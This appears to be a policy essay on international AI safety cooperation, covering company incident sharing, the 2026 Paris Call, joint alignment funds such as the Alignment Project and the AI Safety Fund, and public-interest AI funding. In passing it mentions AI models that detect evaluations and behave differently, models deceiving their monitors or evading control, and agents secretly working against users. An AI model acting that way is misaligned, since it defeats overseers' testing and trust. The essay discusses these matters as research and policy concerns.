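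In February 2026 the Forum announced that members had shared these kinds of information. It did not say which companies had done so or what sort of incidents they had reported. Secrecy about the details is reasonable, but the announcement does not show whether any company fixed a fault because a competitor warned it. The Forum could, without revealing much to attackers, publish how many warnings members sent each year, how long the warnings typically took to reach other members, and how many recipients changed a safeguard.

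Membership is another limit. The six companies named above are all American, and the Future of Life Institute found no information about xAI or Mistral sharing with competitors. For Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai, it lists only duties under Chinese law to report to the authorities. If safety is partly a weakest-link problem, the warnings may not reach the developers that need them most.

### What holds companies back

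Companies have four main reasons to withhold safety information: competition law, trade secrets, liability and reputation. Each has possible remedies, but most of them have drawbacks.

Competition law forbids rivals from coordinating in ways that raise prices or restrict what customers can buy. Telling a competitor about a flaw in a common safeguard is unlikely to break the law. Telling a competitor when the next model will come out is riskier, and agreeing that neither will release one before next year looks much like a cartel, even if the motive is safety. The law therefore discourages agreements on speed, which in the race models reduce danger far more than sharing a single safeguard does.

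Cybersecurity offers a precedent for the easier cases. In 2014, American competition authorities stated that properly designed exchanges of information about cyber threats were unlikely to raise concerns. The next year, Congress exempted such exchanges from competition law and protected participating companies from some lawsuits. Governments could extend similar protection to warnings about, say, a model's knowledge of pathogens. Companies could also have a neutral body collect their reports and pass on only the safety content, or ask the authorities for an opinion in advance.

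An exemption broad enough to let companies agree to a delay would be more dangerous, because large companies could use it to shut out smaller ones. A government order to delay would be safer, since companies that obey a regulator are not making a private agreement.

A trade secret loses its legal protection once its owner publishes it, and a detailed safety report may reveal how a company trained its model or how much computing power it used. Much of what outsiders want to know is less sensitive, such as who can stop a release and how many serious incidents occurred last year. For more sensitive material, Canada's institute has proposed giving different audiences different levels of detail, and independent evaluators can inspect it under a confidentiality agreement. But a company that decides what is secret can also withhold information that is only embarrassing. An evaluator who has seen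 the full report could state publicly whether the deletions changed its conclusions.

Liability discourages companies from even writing down what went wrong. People have sued OpenAI and Google, claiming that their chatbots encouraged users to harm themselves, and a frank internal account of a failure could become evidence in such a case. American aviation partly solves this problem by letting pilots report their own mistakes confidentially to NASA. The aviation regulator generally does not penalise an unintentional violation if the pilot reports it within ten days. A similar rule for AI could keep a company's report out of court while leaving the company liable for the harm. Injured people would then have to prove their case with other evidence, which may be hard if only the company has it.

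Concern for their reputation distorts what companies choose to publish. A developer that admits to ten failures looks worse than one that admits to none, even if the second had twenty. OpenAI published nine reports between February 2024 and February 2026 on people who had tried to misuse its systems, and Anthropic has published similar ones. These reports are useful, but they show the company catching wrongdoers, which makes it look good. The Future of Life Institute lists no comparable series about companies' own models evading control. In response to the institute's survey, OpenAI said it had no written requirement to notify any outside body of an incident.

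A legal duty to report reduces this problem because the honest company no longer stands out. Protecting whistleblowers also helps, since a company gains less by hiding the truth if it expects the truth to come out.

### What the Paris Call adds

Governments and companies addressed several of these obstacles in the Paris Call of 9 November 2026. The Dutch government lists Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom as signatories. The nine companies that signed are Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia. The list changed quickly at first. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists only six governments but includes a tenth company, Sakana AI.

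The wording also changed. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) includes verification among several areas where the signatories want immediate results, but the Canadian copy does not. Verification, meaning ways for one party to check that another is keeping an agreement, is what the rest of the text most lacks. Some of the promises are firmer than others.

| Subject | What the signatories agreed | What would show that they had kept to it |
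|---|---|---|
| Common evaluation framework | To establish one, building on existing frameworks | Evaluators in different countries use it on the same model |
| Public repository | To publish "non-sensitive findings" in a standard format | Companies add unfavourable results as well as good ones |
| Shutdown mechanisms | Developers will implement them, including for training and internal use | An outsider watches a successful test |
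| Independent evaluation | Developers will support it "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" | Outsiders test each major model before release |
| Incident reporting | To strengthen existing arrangements and explore whether a new mechanism would help | A company warns developers or governments abroad in time for them to act |

The repository could spread good methods at little cost. The signatories also want the Network, which published its own guidance for evaluators in July, to help make results comparable. But nobody has defined "non-sensitive" or named someone to decide what qualifies. If companies publish the tests their models pass and classify the others as sensitive, readers will think the models are safer than they are. Medical researchers deal with a similar problem by registering trials before they begin, so that people can see when a result is missing. Evaluators could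 register tests of frontier models in the same way.

Incident reporting has the weakest wording of the five, although it may be the most urgent. At the UN Security Council in September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked for fast, accurate systems to report and classify AI incidents, according to Xinhua. Deadlines and definitions differ from place to place. If a model deceives the people monitoring it, outside any test, in a way that shows a much greater risk of catastrophe, its developer has 15 days to report this in California and 72 hours in New York. Companies that have signed the EU's code must report serious incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity. The Chinese rules that the Future of Life Institute describes concern unlawful content and might not cover such deception.

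The Paris signatories want to align these classifications and include warning signs that appear before serious harm. Near misses are far more common than disasters, so they would give developers much more to learn from, but companies are also more likely to dispute whether a near miss counts.

CeSIA, a French AI safety group, objects that the Call lacks means of enforcement, as Stanciuc reports. The text contains no deadlines or penalties. It also sets no shared limits on risk, so each company can still choose its own threshold, the part of the Seoul frameworks that Stelling and colleagues found poorly defined. The governments did promise confidential channels for whistleblowers and recognised a need to clarify who is responsible for large-scale damage, including across borders. These promises may do more for disclosure than the repository if governments turn them into law.

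The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, although the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions. Google still shares information with the US government that it has not promised to share with other governments. Tanner and colleagues report that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI agreed in May 2026 to let CAISI, the American institute, evaluate models before release, as Anthropic and OpenAI had done in 2024.

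### A broader call and a narrower partnership

Seven weeks before the Paris meeting, a larger group of governments had asked for more. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), published by the President of the Republic of Finland, lists leaders and ministers of 20 countries and the President of the European Commission. By the next day the number of countries had risen to 21, according to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026).

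They wanted mandatory testing before deployment, with enough access for independent evaluators to assess the risks. They also asked governments to share reports of serious incidents. They asked UN members to explore creating an international institution that would set standards, make verification possible and convene states when models crossed agreed levels of capability.

No company signed the September call, and by November its firmest demands had softened. Mandatory testing became support for evaluation "where appropriate", and the possible institution became a possible "cooperation mechanism". Companies may have insisted on these changes as a condition of signing. The different set of governments could also explain them. Only five of the countries on the Finnish list (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway) also signed in Paris, while fifteen, including Germany, Kenya and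 Singapore, did not.

Selection probably affects which governments sign, as it does with companies, because a government with no frontier company at home gives up little by calling for mandatory tests. The United States and China, where most of the leading developers are based, did not join the September call, and neither did the United Kingdom, France, Japan or India. France, which has Mistral, later hosted the November call. That text is weaker, but Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI signed it, so outsiders can at least hold them to it.

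Britain and Canada offer a smaller and more practical model. On 13 October 2026 they renewed a partnership that began in May 2024. The Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026) sets out plans to develop compatible security standards and regularly exchange information on frontier capabilities, emerging risks and evaluation methods. The two countries can share sensitive reports through the channels of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance that also includes Australia, New Zealand and the United States.

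These channels already carry secrets, so officials can use them to share working details of an attack that could not go in a public repository. But outsiders will rarely learn whether the arrangement works, and countries outside the alliance get nothing from it directly. The United States and China agreed in September on their own incident channel, which may be just as hard for outsiders to judge.

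Britain and Canada are close allies and have both contributed to the Network's joint tests, but more than two years after the first agreement they are still only "exploring" staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations between their institutes. They also depend on what companies choose to tell them, since most of the leading developers are based in the United States. A staff exchange would at least give the two governments evidence they could safely publish, such as how many evaluators moved and which tests the host institute adopted afterwards.

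## A joint fund for alignment research

Grants are easier for the public to trace than confidential warnings, because funders usually announce who received the money and what for. The main record of countries jointly funding alignment research, which aims to make AI systems act as intended, comes from the Alignment Project, a fund led by Britain's AI Security Institute. Governments and developers are all tempted to free ride on this research, so funding it is a natural test of whether joint funding works.

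### From £15 million to £27 million

The fund opened on 30 July 2025 with more than £15 million. The UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development* lists the first backers, including Canada's AI safety institute, the Canadian research organisation CIFAR, two British public research funders, Amazon Web Services, Anthropic and several philanthropic and investment funds.

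This was a large sum for the field. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* estimated that Open Philanthropy, the largest charitable funder of such work, had spent about $12 million on technical alignment and oversight projects the year before. (Open Philanthropy was also Transformer's main funder.)

The fund received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, according to the AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. The institute shortlisted 101 and funded 60. Geoffrey Irving, then the institute's chief scientist, had appealed for more money on social media after his team read the applications. He wrote that about 100 looked very promising but that the fund was £13 million to £17 million short.

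By February 2026 the coalition had raised another £12 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. Microsoft, Australia's AI safety institute and three private funders also joined. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* put the total at over £27 million and the number of countries with funded projects at eight. If all of it went to the 60 projects, each would receive £450,000 on average. But the announcements don't separate cash from computing credits and private investment, so the average cash grant may be smaller.

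### Who chooses, and what the researchers get

Applicants first submitted a short outline. Institute staff called research sponsors judged whether it was relevant, feasible, innovative and likely to produce something people could use, and whether the team could deliver it. Each shortlisted team then spent three or four weeks improving its proposal with a sponsor.

A separate panel reviewed the full proposals, and a selection board made the final decisions (AI Security Institute, *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions*, 2025). Research sponsors could not sit on the panel because they might have favoured proposals they had helped to write.

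Cash grants range from £50,000 to £1 million, and the funders were willing to consider larger ones. Researchers can also get computing credits for experiments that few universities could afford, and regular advice from the institute's alignment researchers. Companies can receive private investment in exchange for equity.

The institute normally pays each month in arrears, once a team has reported on its milestones. Waiting for payment is harder for a small non-profit than for a large university, though the institute may pay once in advance in exceptional cases. Researchers own what they invent, but they must give the Alignment Project a free worldwide licence to use it and to pass that right on to others. This could help a good method spread to developers who did not help fund it.

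### How far the money is pooled

The Alignment Project has a single application form, but its funders keep much of the money separate. The AI Security Institute's *How to apply* states that each funder may score applications by its own criteria and set its own grant terms.

| Funder | Contribution | Where it goes |
|---|---|---|
| British government | Grants | Researchers in Britain and abroad |
| CIFAR | $1 million | Four projects in Canada |
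| Amazon Web Services | Up to £5 million in computing credits, offered at launch | Funded teams that need computing power |
| OpenAI | £5.6 million | More projects from the proposals already reviewed |
| Venture capital funds | Investment | Companies, in exchange for equity |

Canada's contribution is the clearest case of parallel funding. Brooks (2026), in *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative*, reports that each of the four Canadian projects gets $165,000 for one year, possibly followed by a second. The first year therefore costs $660,000, and the remaining $340,000 would fund a second year for at most two of them. CIFAR also counts these projects among the sixteen in Canada's own AI safety research programme.

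Some British funding goes to researchers abroad. The ELLIS Institute (2026) in Tübingen, Germany, says that Britain's technology department is paying five of the institute's researchers to work full time on a project for two years.

This mixture lets researchers apply once to reach many funders, who can share the work of reviewing. But a strong proposal from a country with no funder in the coalition depends on Britain or the private backers for money.

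Fully pooling the money might not have worked much better, because the Alignment Project funds sixty separate projects, most of them small enough for one funder to afford, rather than one large project that no country would pay for alone. For this kind of research, funders may gain more from sharing reviewers and a shortlist than from pooling their money.

### What the researchers are studying

The German project studies models that can tell when they are being tested. Such a model might behave well during an evaluation but differently in ordinary use, and then even a perfectly run joint test would give the wrong answer. The researchers plan to measure this awareness and find ways to reduce it. They have promised to publish their benchmarks, data sets and code, so AI safety institutes in other countries could use them for free.

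Bei Jiang at the University of Alberta is studying failures too rare for ordinary tests to catch. If a model gives a dangerous answer once in every million requests, a test with 10,000 requests has about a 99 percent chance of finding nothing wrong. A perfect score on that test would only rule out failure rates above about 3 in 10,000, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. If the public sent this model 100 million requests a day, it would give about 100 dangerous answers daily. Jiang plans to estimate such small rates with statistical tools designed for rare events, which AI evaluators seldom use.

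LawZero, a non-profit founded by Yoshua Bengio, is building a system called Scientist AI. One part proposes hypotheses and another checks them, and the two communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning. LawZero trains the checking part to have as little agency as possible, to reduce the risk that it deceives people or pursues hidden aims. The system also tracks the source of information from the web and how far to trust it. The design would be much less useful if the written exchange did not reflect what determined the system's answers.

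Other grants went to economists who study how rules and incentives could shape the behaviour of AI systems, and to a Stanford team trying to make the outcome of training more predictable.

These are all plans, with few results to judge yet. The institute expected most projects to last between six months and two years, with one year as the default, so many will still be running at the end of 2026. So far the fund has clearly reached activity, the first of the four steps between a declaration and a reduction in risk. If another institute starts using the German benchmarks, that could be an early sign of adoption.

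### The second round

In February 2026 the AI Security Institute and the government both announced that a second round would open that summer. The institute's *The Alignment Project* later replaced the announcement with a notice that a similar programme was unlikely in 2026, although the institute expected to offer other academic grants. The notice gave no reason.

Staff departures may be part of the reason the institute dropped the plan. Irving and other members of the team that ran the fund are among the founders of a new alignment research organisation, according to *Resolution (fka Sequent)*. But the institute could also have run out of money for grants or changed its priorities.

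A gap in funding matters more for this fund than for an established one, because the institute wanted to attract people from fields such as economics and mathematics who had never worked on alignment. They may go back to their old subjects if no more funding follows a one-year grant. Fudenberg and Koh's model gives another reason to prefer a lasting programme to a single round.

*Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* describes a grant to Resolution worth more than four times the Alignment Project's £27 million, all from one foundation, the former Open Philanthropy. A rich enough funder can evidently pay for alignment research on this scale alone. But the grant went to one organisation, while the Alignment Project spread its smaller sum over sixty teams with very different ideas. Spreading the money seems sensible while nobody knows which approach will work.

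### The AI Safety Fund

The Frontier Model Forum, the industry body through which companies warn each other about dangerous flaws, has an older and smaller fund, the AI Safety Fund. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several philanthropic partners set it up in October 2023 with more than $10 million.

The AI Safety Fund has paid out two rounds of grants. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*, from December 2025, names 11 recipients of more than $5 million, chosen from over 100 proposals. Much of this work is closer to product testing than the Alignment Project's is. For example, Apollo Research is building monitors to detect AI agents that secretly work against their users, and SecureBio is testing whether agents can carry out tasks that would enable large-scale harm. The fund asked for these proposals in late 2024, about a year before the Forum announced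 the recipients, while the Alignment Project announced its first grants less than seven months after opening.

The AI Safety Fund still exists, but its next grants will be narrower. The Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund* states that the remaining money is reserved for small, specific projects on urgent problems. It does not say how much is left or give a date for another general round.

The fund has also lost some of its independence. The Meridian Institute, an outside organisation, originally ran the fund, but announced in June 2025 that the institute was closing. The Forum has managed the fund directly since then, so an association of AI companies now oversees grants for independent tests of frontier models, including the kind its members sell. The Forum describes its review of proposals as rigorous, but the December announcement doesn't name the reviewers.

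### Companies that pay for research on their own products

A company that helps pay for safety research could steer it away from awkward questions about its own models. It could do this without suppressing any results, by favouring abstract topics or researchers who seem unlikely to embarrass it. Researchers who hope for another grant might also soften their conclusions without anyone asking them to.

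OpenAI provided about a fifth of the Alignment Project's £27 million. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* states that the company's money does not influence how the fund selects projects and only allows more of the already vetted projects to go ahead. This is plausible because applications had closed five months before OpenAI announced its grant. The timing would be less of a safeguard in a second round, where OpenAI would be a backer from the start, as Anthropic and Amazon were in the first.

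The fund has other safeguards. A government institute leads it, a panel separate from the research sponsors reviews the full proposals, and the institute considers conflicts of interest from the first stage. Yet the written rules allow funders more influence than OpenAI says it uses. Funders can add their own scoring methods, and any limits on publication are settled case by case, depending on the funder. A company could therefore follow the rules and still have some influence over which projects it supports and what the public learns from them.

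OpenAI also argues that companies are best placed to do research that needs frontier models and a great deal of computing power, while outsiders can contribute more through exploratory and theoretical work. This division of labour may be efficient, but it would leave companies as the main judges of their own products, because general theorems about AI rarely reveal problems with a particular company's products. The German project on test awareness, which the British government is funding, deals more directly with how real products behave.

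Some conflicts of interest involve individuals. Bengio sits on the AI Security Institute's board of expert advisers, who guide the fund's direction and research focus. LawZero, which he founded, received a grant. The advisers do not appear to choose the projects, and LawZero may well have earned its grant. But the institute presented LawZero as one of three examples in its announcement without mentioning Bengio's advisory role or whether he had stood aside from any decisions.

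In September 2026, Matt Clifford resigned as chair of ARIA, one of the British public agencies behind the fund, over a job at Anthropic, another of its backers. Stan (2026) reported in *Matt Clifford quits ARIA* that members of Parliament wanted to know how anyone had cleared the conflict of interest. The chair of a parliamentary committee still had questions after the resignation, according to Times Higher Education's *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role* (2026). Checks on individual applications would not catch a conflict at the top of a funding body, though the case does not show that anyone influenced a grant.

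Refusing company money would also have a drawback, because taxpayers and charities would then pay for research that benefits AI companies. It would be better to take the money on stricter terms, with companies paying before anyone selects projects and giving up any right to score applications or restrict publication. The institute could also publish which funder paid for each project, so that readers could see whether companies were paying mainly for research on the questions least likely to trouble them.

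### What would show that the fund added anything

Each team must submit a final report, which the institute will check against the outcomes agreed at the start. This check can show that researchers did the work, but not that they needed the grant to do it. According to the AI Security Institute's *Grants*, the institute asks applicants to its separate Challenge Fund for research that "would not otherwise occur without this funding". The Alignment Project's five published criteria do not include this test.

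An evaluator could compare the 60 funded projects with the 41 shortlisted proposals that received no grant, finding out which of the rejected teams went ahead anyway, who paid for them and what they produced. If 30 of the funded projects and 10 of the rejected proposals led to a method that another laboratory used, chance would be unlikely to explain the difference. It easily could if the counts were 18 and 8.

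The panel presumably chose the proposals it thought best, so the funded projects should do somewhat better even if the money made no difference. Comparing only the proposals that scored just above and just below the cut-off would largely solve this problem, but it would leave very few projects to compare. The institute would also need to have kept the scores, and the evaluator would need to know which proposals the board rejected on merit and which it could not afford. Irving's figures suggest this distinction matters. The £12 million raised later came close to the lower end of the gap he described, yet about 40 percent of the shortlist still went without a grant.

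His appeal is also the best evidence so far that the later contributions let the fund support more research. The fund had more promising proposals than money, so an extra £12 million probably paid for additional grants. But the researchers might have found support elsewhere, and the funders might have spent the same sums on alignment without a coalition.

CIFAR's case shows why an evaluator should question the funders as well as the researchers. CIFAR already had twelve AI safety projects in its Canadian programme and might have added these four on its own. Before crediting the coalition with them, an evaluator would want to see CIFAR's earlier budget plans and know whether it would have found and funded these researchers without the shared competition. If the $1 million came from money already set aside for AI safety, Canada's membership may have changed which projects CIFAR chose without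 increasing its spending.

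## Funds for AI in the public interest

CIFAR might have paid for its four Canadian projects without a coalition, and there is a similar doubt about much larger sums for AI in the public interest. Since 2025, governments, companies and foundations have pledged hundreds of millions of dollars for language data, open software and tools to audit AI systems. Most of this work is not safety research, so any safety benefit would be indirect.

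### Current AI's $400 million

At the Paris summit in February 2025, France and its partners launched Current AI, a non-profit that makes grants and helps build AI products. The MacArthur Foundation's *Governments, philanthropies and tech companies launch new partnership* (2025) puts the initial investment at $400 million. It lists seven core partners: the French government, Google, Salesforce, the AI Collaborative (part of eBay founder Pierre Omidyar's philanthropy) and the Ford, MacArthur and Patrick J. McGovern foundations. Eight other countries joined as partners, but the announcement gives no sum for any of them, so some may have offered only political support.

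Current AI's partners aim to raise $2.5 billion over five years. France pledged €100 million, about a quarter of the first $400 million, according to The Next Web's *A $400M nonprofit backed by France and DeepMind*. The July 2026 article put total commitments at more than $400 million, which suggests they had grown little in 17 months. If so, Current AI needs nearly $600 million a year in new commitments to reach its goal on time.

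Funders can also back out of a commitment before they have paid all of it. For example, a funder that promises $20 million over five years can change its mind after the first year. Kahn (2025), in *France, tech companies and philanthropies back $400 million foundation*, called the foundation's money an endowment, which usually means a sum the foundation already holds, but the launch announcement calls it an investment. Neither the announcement nor The Next Web reports how much the funders have paid in.

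Current AI made its first grants in June 2026, sixteen months after its launch. The Alignment Project made its first grants less than seven months after launching. Current AI's slow start may be partly due to a late change of leadership, since its chief executive, Ayah Bdeir, joined only in January 2026. The grants totalled $3.2 million, or 0.8 percent of $400 million, and went to four organisations in Kenya, Lebanon and the Brazilian Amazon. This total excludes any spending on Current AI's own products. When an interviewer asked whether so small a sum could make a difference, Bdeir said that scale "is not always the measure".

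Humanity AI, an American fund, has also granted far less so far than the total it announced. An older European fund has already granted more than the amount pledged in its latest round.

| Fund | Headline sum | Grants from the pool |
|---|---|---|
| Current AI | Over $400 million committed by July 2026 | First $3.2 million in June 2026 |
| Humanity AI (United States) | Over $500 million expected over five years | First $8 million in May 2026 |
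| European AI & Society Fund | €10 million in new pledges | €13.6 million since 2020 |

The figures for Humanity AI come from the Mellon Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* (2026) and the MacArthur Foundation's *$10 Million to Advance AI By and For People*. Those for the European fund come from the European AI & Society Fund's *18 funding partners pledge €10million to redirect AI*. Parallel funding may explain part of the gap at Humanity AI. MacArthur, for example, announced $10 million in "aligned" grants to support the initiative.

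Current AI's goal may also include parallel funding. *Apertus becomes the foundation model of Current AI's new chatbot*, from the Swiss university EPFL, describes the organisation as "mobilizing" $2.5 billion, which could cover money its partners spend themselves. One core partner, the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, made $75.8 million in AI grants of its own in 2025, more than twenty times Current AI's first round. If Current AI counted such grants, it could come much closer to its goal without paying for anything new.

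### From a six-week build to a working device

The June grants are too recent to have produced much, so a product that Current AI helped build with Bhashini is easier to follow from start to result. Bhashini is an Indian government programme that has developed language technology since 2023. The partners showed a prototype at the New Delhi summit on 20 February 2026, in a session that Digital Watch's *Inclusive AI* (2026) summarises and transcribes. Bdeir said the work had taken five or six weeks.

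The device is a handheld computer that works without the internet. In its main application, a person with impaired vision presses a button and asks about their surroundings. One model turns the speech into text and another translates it into English. A language model then answers using a picture from the camera, and the device translates the answer back and reads it aloud.

During the demonstration, the device correctly named three brands of chocolate bar on a table. The question was in English, so it presumably did not test the translation steps, although the team also asked questions in Hindi. Even if each of the device's five steps were right 95 percent of the time, with independent errors, the whole chain would be right only about 77 percent of the time. Shalindra Pal Singh of Bhashini said the team had compressed the models to fit the device without losing accuracy. Someone asking which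 medicine bottle they are holding also needs to know how often the full chain gives a wrong answer, and in which languages.

Working offline keeps a user's questions and pictures private, but it reduces safety because the makers cannot see failures unless people report them, and a fix reaches a device only when somebody updates it.

Bhashini then offered $110,000 for a contest in which developers would build on the prototype. By July 2026 Current AI had released the design, called Suno Sutra, for anyone to use, and it covered 22 Indian languages. Here the money led to a product within months, but The Next Web doesn't report how many people use it. The first good sign of adoption would be people using applications from the contest in daily life.

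Current AI's contribution is harder to separate from Bhashini's. Bhashini already had about 250 language models and a service handling 15 million requests a day, and it also paid for the contest. Current AI brought a hardware engineer, a development platform and a deadline. Without this help, Bhashini might have built an offline device later, or it might have continued to offer only its online service.

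In July, Current AI launched a second product, an experimental chatbot called Alpha Chat. Ten organisations, including Hugging Face, Mozilla and the MIT Media Lab, built it in seven weeks. It runs on Apertus, an open Swiss language model, and is the first milestone in a year-long effort to build an AI product entirely from open-source parts. Current AI has also agreed with the Japanese company Sakana AI to build shared open technology for Japanese and for communities in the Global South.

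### Too many funders to credit one

One of the four June grants pays for data sets in more than 50 African languages. The grant's description closely matches the work of the Masakhane African Languages Hub, whose parent foundation is in Kilifi, Kenya. The hub also shows why it is hard to credit one fund with a result.

The Gates Foundation's *Masakhane Research Foundation* (2025) records a grant of almost $5 million over 40 months to the parent foundation. Microsoft's *LINGUA Africa Open Call* describes another programme, which the hub runs with Microsoft, the Gates Foundation and Google's charitable arm. The programme offered up to $250,000 per project and chose 26 winners from more than 800 applications, according to Brittle Paper's *Masakhane Names 26 Grantees for LINGUA Africa* (2026). If every winner received the maximum, the programme would pay out $6.5 million, twice the total of Current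 AI's first grants.

Suppose a clinic's speech software understands Luganda much better in 2028. Each of these funders could claim credit for the whole improvement, and so could the company that made the software. Their claims would add up to several times the real effect. A more careful fund would publish a list of the data sets that it alone had paid for.

Older funds tend to report what is easy to count. The European AI & Society Fund, for example, states that it has worked with 20 funders and supported organisations in 27 countries since 2020. These self-reported figures indicate that the fund has lasted and distributed money, but they do not measure what the grants changed.

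Language projects allow a stronger evaluation because anyone can test the same software before and after a data set appears. An outside evaluator could compare languages that won funding with similar ones whose projects narrowly missed it. Suppose speech software's error rate fell from 40 to 25 percent in the funded languages and from 40 to 32 percent in the others. The 8-point drop in the unfunded languages would reflect improvements companies were making anyway, so the funding would account for about 7 of the 15 points in the funded ones. The evaluator would also have to check that the unfunded projects hadn't found money elsewhere, which is quite possible with so many funders interested in African languages.

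### The United Nations' proposed fund

The UN has discussed a larger fund since 2024, when an advisory body to the Secretary-General proposed one alongside a global training network, according to IISD's *Secretary-General's Advisory Body Makes Proposals to Govern AI for Humanity*. The fund would help developing countries obtain AI models, computing power and training. *UN wants global AI fund to help developing nations adapt to tech* reports that Wendy Hall, a member of the advisory body, warned that without such a fund "we risk going down the same route as we did with climate change". Rich countries had promised poorer ones $100 billion a year in climate finance by 2020 and reached that sum two years late.

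Member states responded cautiously, asking the Secretary-General only for "voluntary financing options" that take the proposal into account, according to the United Nations' *Objective 5.9*. António Guterres submitted those options in July 2025. They were meant to help every country reach a "minimum irreducible AI capacity", according to Digital Watch's *UN Secretary-General report outlines voluntary financing options for AI capacity building*.

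At the New Delhi summit in February 2026, Guterres set a target of $3 billion, which he described as less than one percent of a single technology company's annual revenue (United Nations, 2026). Divided equally among 120 countries, the sum would give each $25 million. This could pay for training many officials and for a good testing laboratory, but not for much of the computing power that frontier models need. Martin Tisné, who founded Current AI, told Kahn that a lack of data limits public-interest AI more than a lack of computing power does. If Tisné is right, a modest fund could still achieve a good deal.

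By July 2026 Guterres was still promising to present recommendations for the fund soon, according to The Eastleigh Voice's *UN chief António Guterres calls for Global AI Fund*. The training network had moved faster, with more than 20 countries, including China, having nominated centres, perhaps because nominating an existing centre costs a government much less than paying into a fund.

A voluntary fund also does little about free riding. Guterres argues that AI businesses would benefit from the fund too, but each business would gain new customers whether or not it had contributed. Pledges that take effect only once others have promised, say, $2 billion would give contributors more confidence that they were not paying alone.

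### The July meetings in Geneva

Supporters of capacity-building could make their case at the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held directly before the AI for Good summit. It had sessions on AI's opportunities, the gap between countries, safety, and human rights and oversight. The Dialogue has no money to distribute, and its current mandate allows only one more meeting. Tanner and colleagues report that some participants in a later discussion at Brookings saw it as the first real opportunity for governments in the Global South to shape AI governance, while others found the talks abstract.

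The summit is more practical and covers much more than charity projects. Its 2026 programme included the security of AI agents and a workshop on 8 July about ways to benchmark AI. A Chinese research academy also invited organisations everywhere to pool their tools for evaluating models. Testers who would not meet at a Network gathering can at least compare methods at the summit.

A new body, the AI for Good Global Commission, also met for the first time that week. Rwandan president Paul Kagame, Salesforce chief executive Marc Benioff and the head of the International Telecommunication Union had launched it on 2 July. Its roughly 44 members include heads of state or government from countries such as Estonia, Nigeria and Singapore, heads of UN agencies, and executives from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia.

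The commission's priority is the 2.2 billion people who are still offline. It could help with safety if its members agreed on practices such as testing AI in local languages before governments buy it. But several companies on the commission sell chips or computing services, so they have a commercial reason to prefer wider access over slower, more careful purchasing.

### A possible bargain between richer and poorer countries

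Organisers of the Global Dialogue spent six months consulting governments, companies, researchers and civil society, and received more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first. Most other groups ranked safety first, and transparency, accountability and human oversight also scored highly.

The governments' choice is easy to understand. The UN's scientific panel found that the United States has about 75 percent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15 percent, leaving about 10 percent for everyone else. Ministers in most other countries can do almost nothing about how companies train frontier models, but they can decide whether to train officials or buy equipment.

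These rankings do not show that governments care little about safety. If 55 of 100 governments put capacity first and safety second, and the other 45 did the reverse, capacity would rank first even though nearly half preferred safety. Some governments may also think safety requires capacity, since a regulator without skilled staff can't check a company's tests. Tanner and colleagues do not separate richer governments from poorer ones, and the people who sent submissions were not a random sample of any group.

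Still, different priorities can make a trade possible. Richer countries could pay for training and equipment, and poorer countries could report AI incidents, test models in local languages and adopt compatible rules. Suppose the training costs a richer country $3 million and is worth $5 million to a poorer one, and the incident reports cost the poorer country $2 million and are worth $4 million to the richer one. The richer country would gain $1 million and the poorer one $3 million.

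Each side would worry that the other might stop cooperating after getting what it wanted. A donor could cut its funding once the rules were in place, and a recipient could accept the training and send no reports. Paying in yearly instalments would limit both risks. Poorer countries may reasonably object that they did not create the danger and should not have to earn help in dealing with it.

The bargain would also not slow the race to build frontier AI, which is the most dangerous part of AI development. Countries without frontier companies have no training runs to slow down, so they can mainly offer information, markets and diplomatic support. The United States sent working-level officials to Geneva, where White House adviser Katie Strickland emphasised adoption and economic growth. A deal between poorer countries and rich ones other than the United States could improve testing and incident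 reports around the world without changing the speed of the frontier race.

### Whether the money makes AI safer

Public-interest funds support safety most directly through testing tools and local-language data. In the Network's joint exercises, safeguards were usually weaker outside English, and AI graders often accepted answers that native speakers rejected. Funds can pay for the missing data and reviewers. The Masakhane hub's 2026 call asked for studies of how AI performs in real African settings, according to HapaKenya's *Masakhane Hub launches landmark funding initiative* (2026). One of Current AI's first grants also helped fund tools for auditing AI systems.

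Local knowledge can correct errors in a model that a translator in a distant office would miss. At the New Delhi session, the Indian official Abhishek Singh described women in Jharkhand, a state in eastern India, who were labelling pictures for an AI system. One young woman pointed out that an insect was good for the plants, not harmful. A farmer using a model trained on the wrong label might have sprayed the crop for no reason.

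But language data is dual-use. The Farsi results in the Network's agent exercise suggested that a model that gets better at a language may also become more dangerous in it. A large Kiswahili data set could help a model answer a nurse's questions, but it could also help the model write convincing messages for a swindler. Funders could reduce this problem by paying for safety tests alongside each large data set and keeping some of the tests private.

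Current AI's products may also spread everyday safety features. Alpha Chat does not present itself as a person or encourage people to keep chatting, and it shows them how much time they have spent. These features matter because the UN panel's report documents links between severe mental health harms and chatbots that flatter their users. Others can copy the features because the software is open. According to EPFL, Current AI chose the underlying model for its openness, governance, language abilities and the origin of its data. EPFL does not list resistance to misuse among these criteria, although one of the ten partners supplied safety tools.

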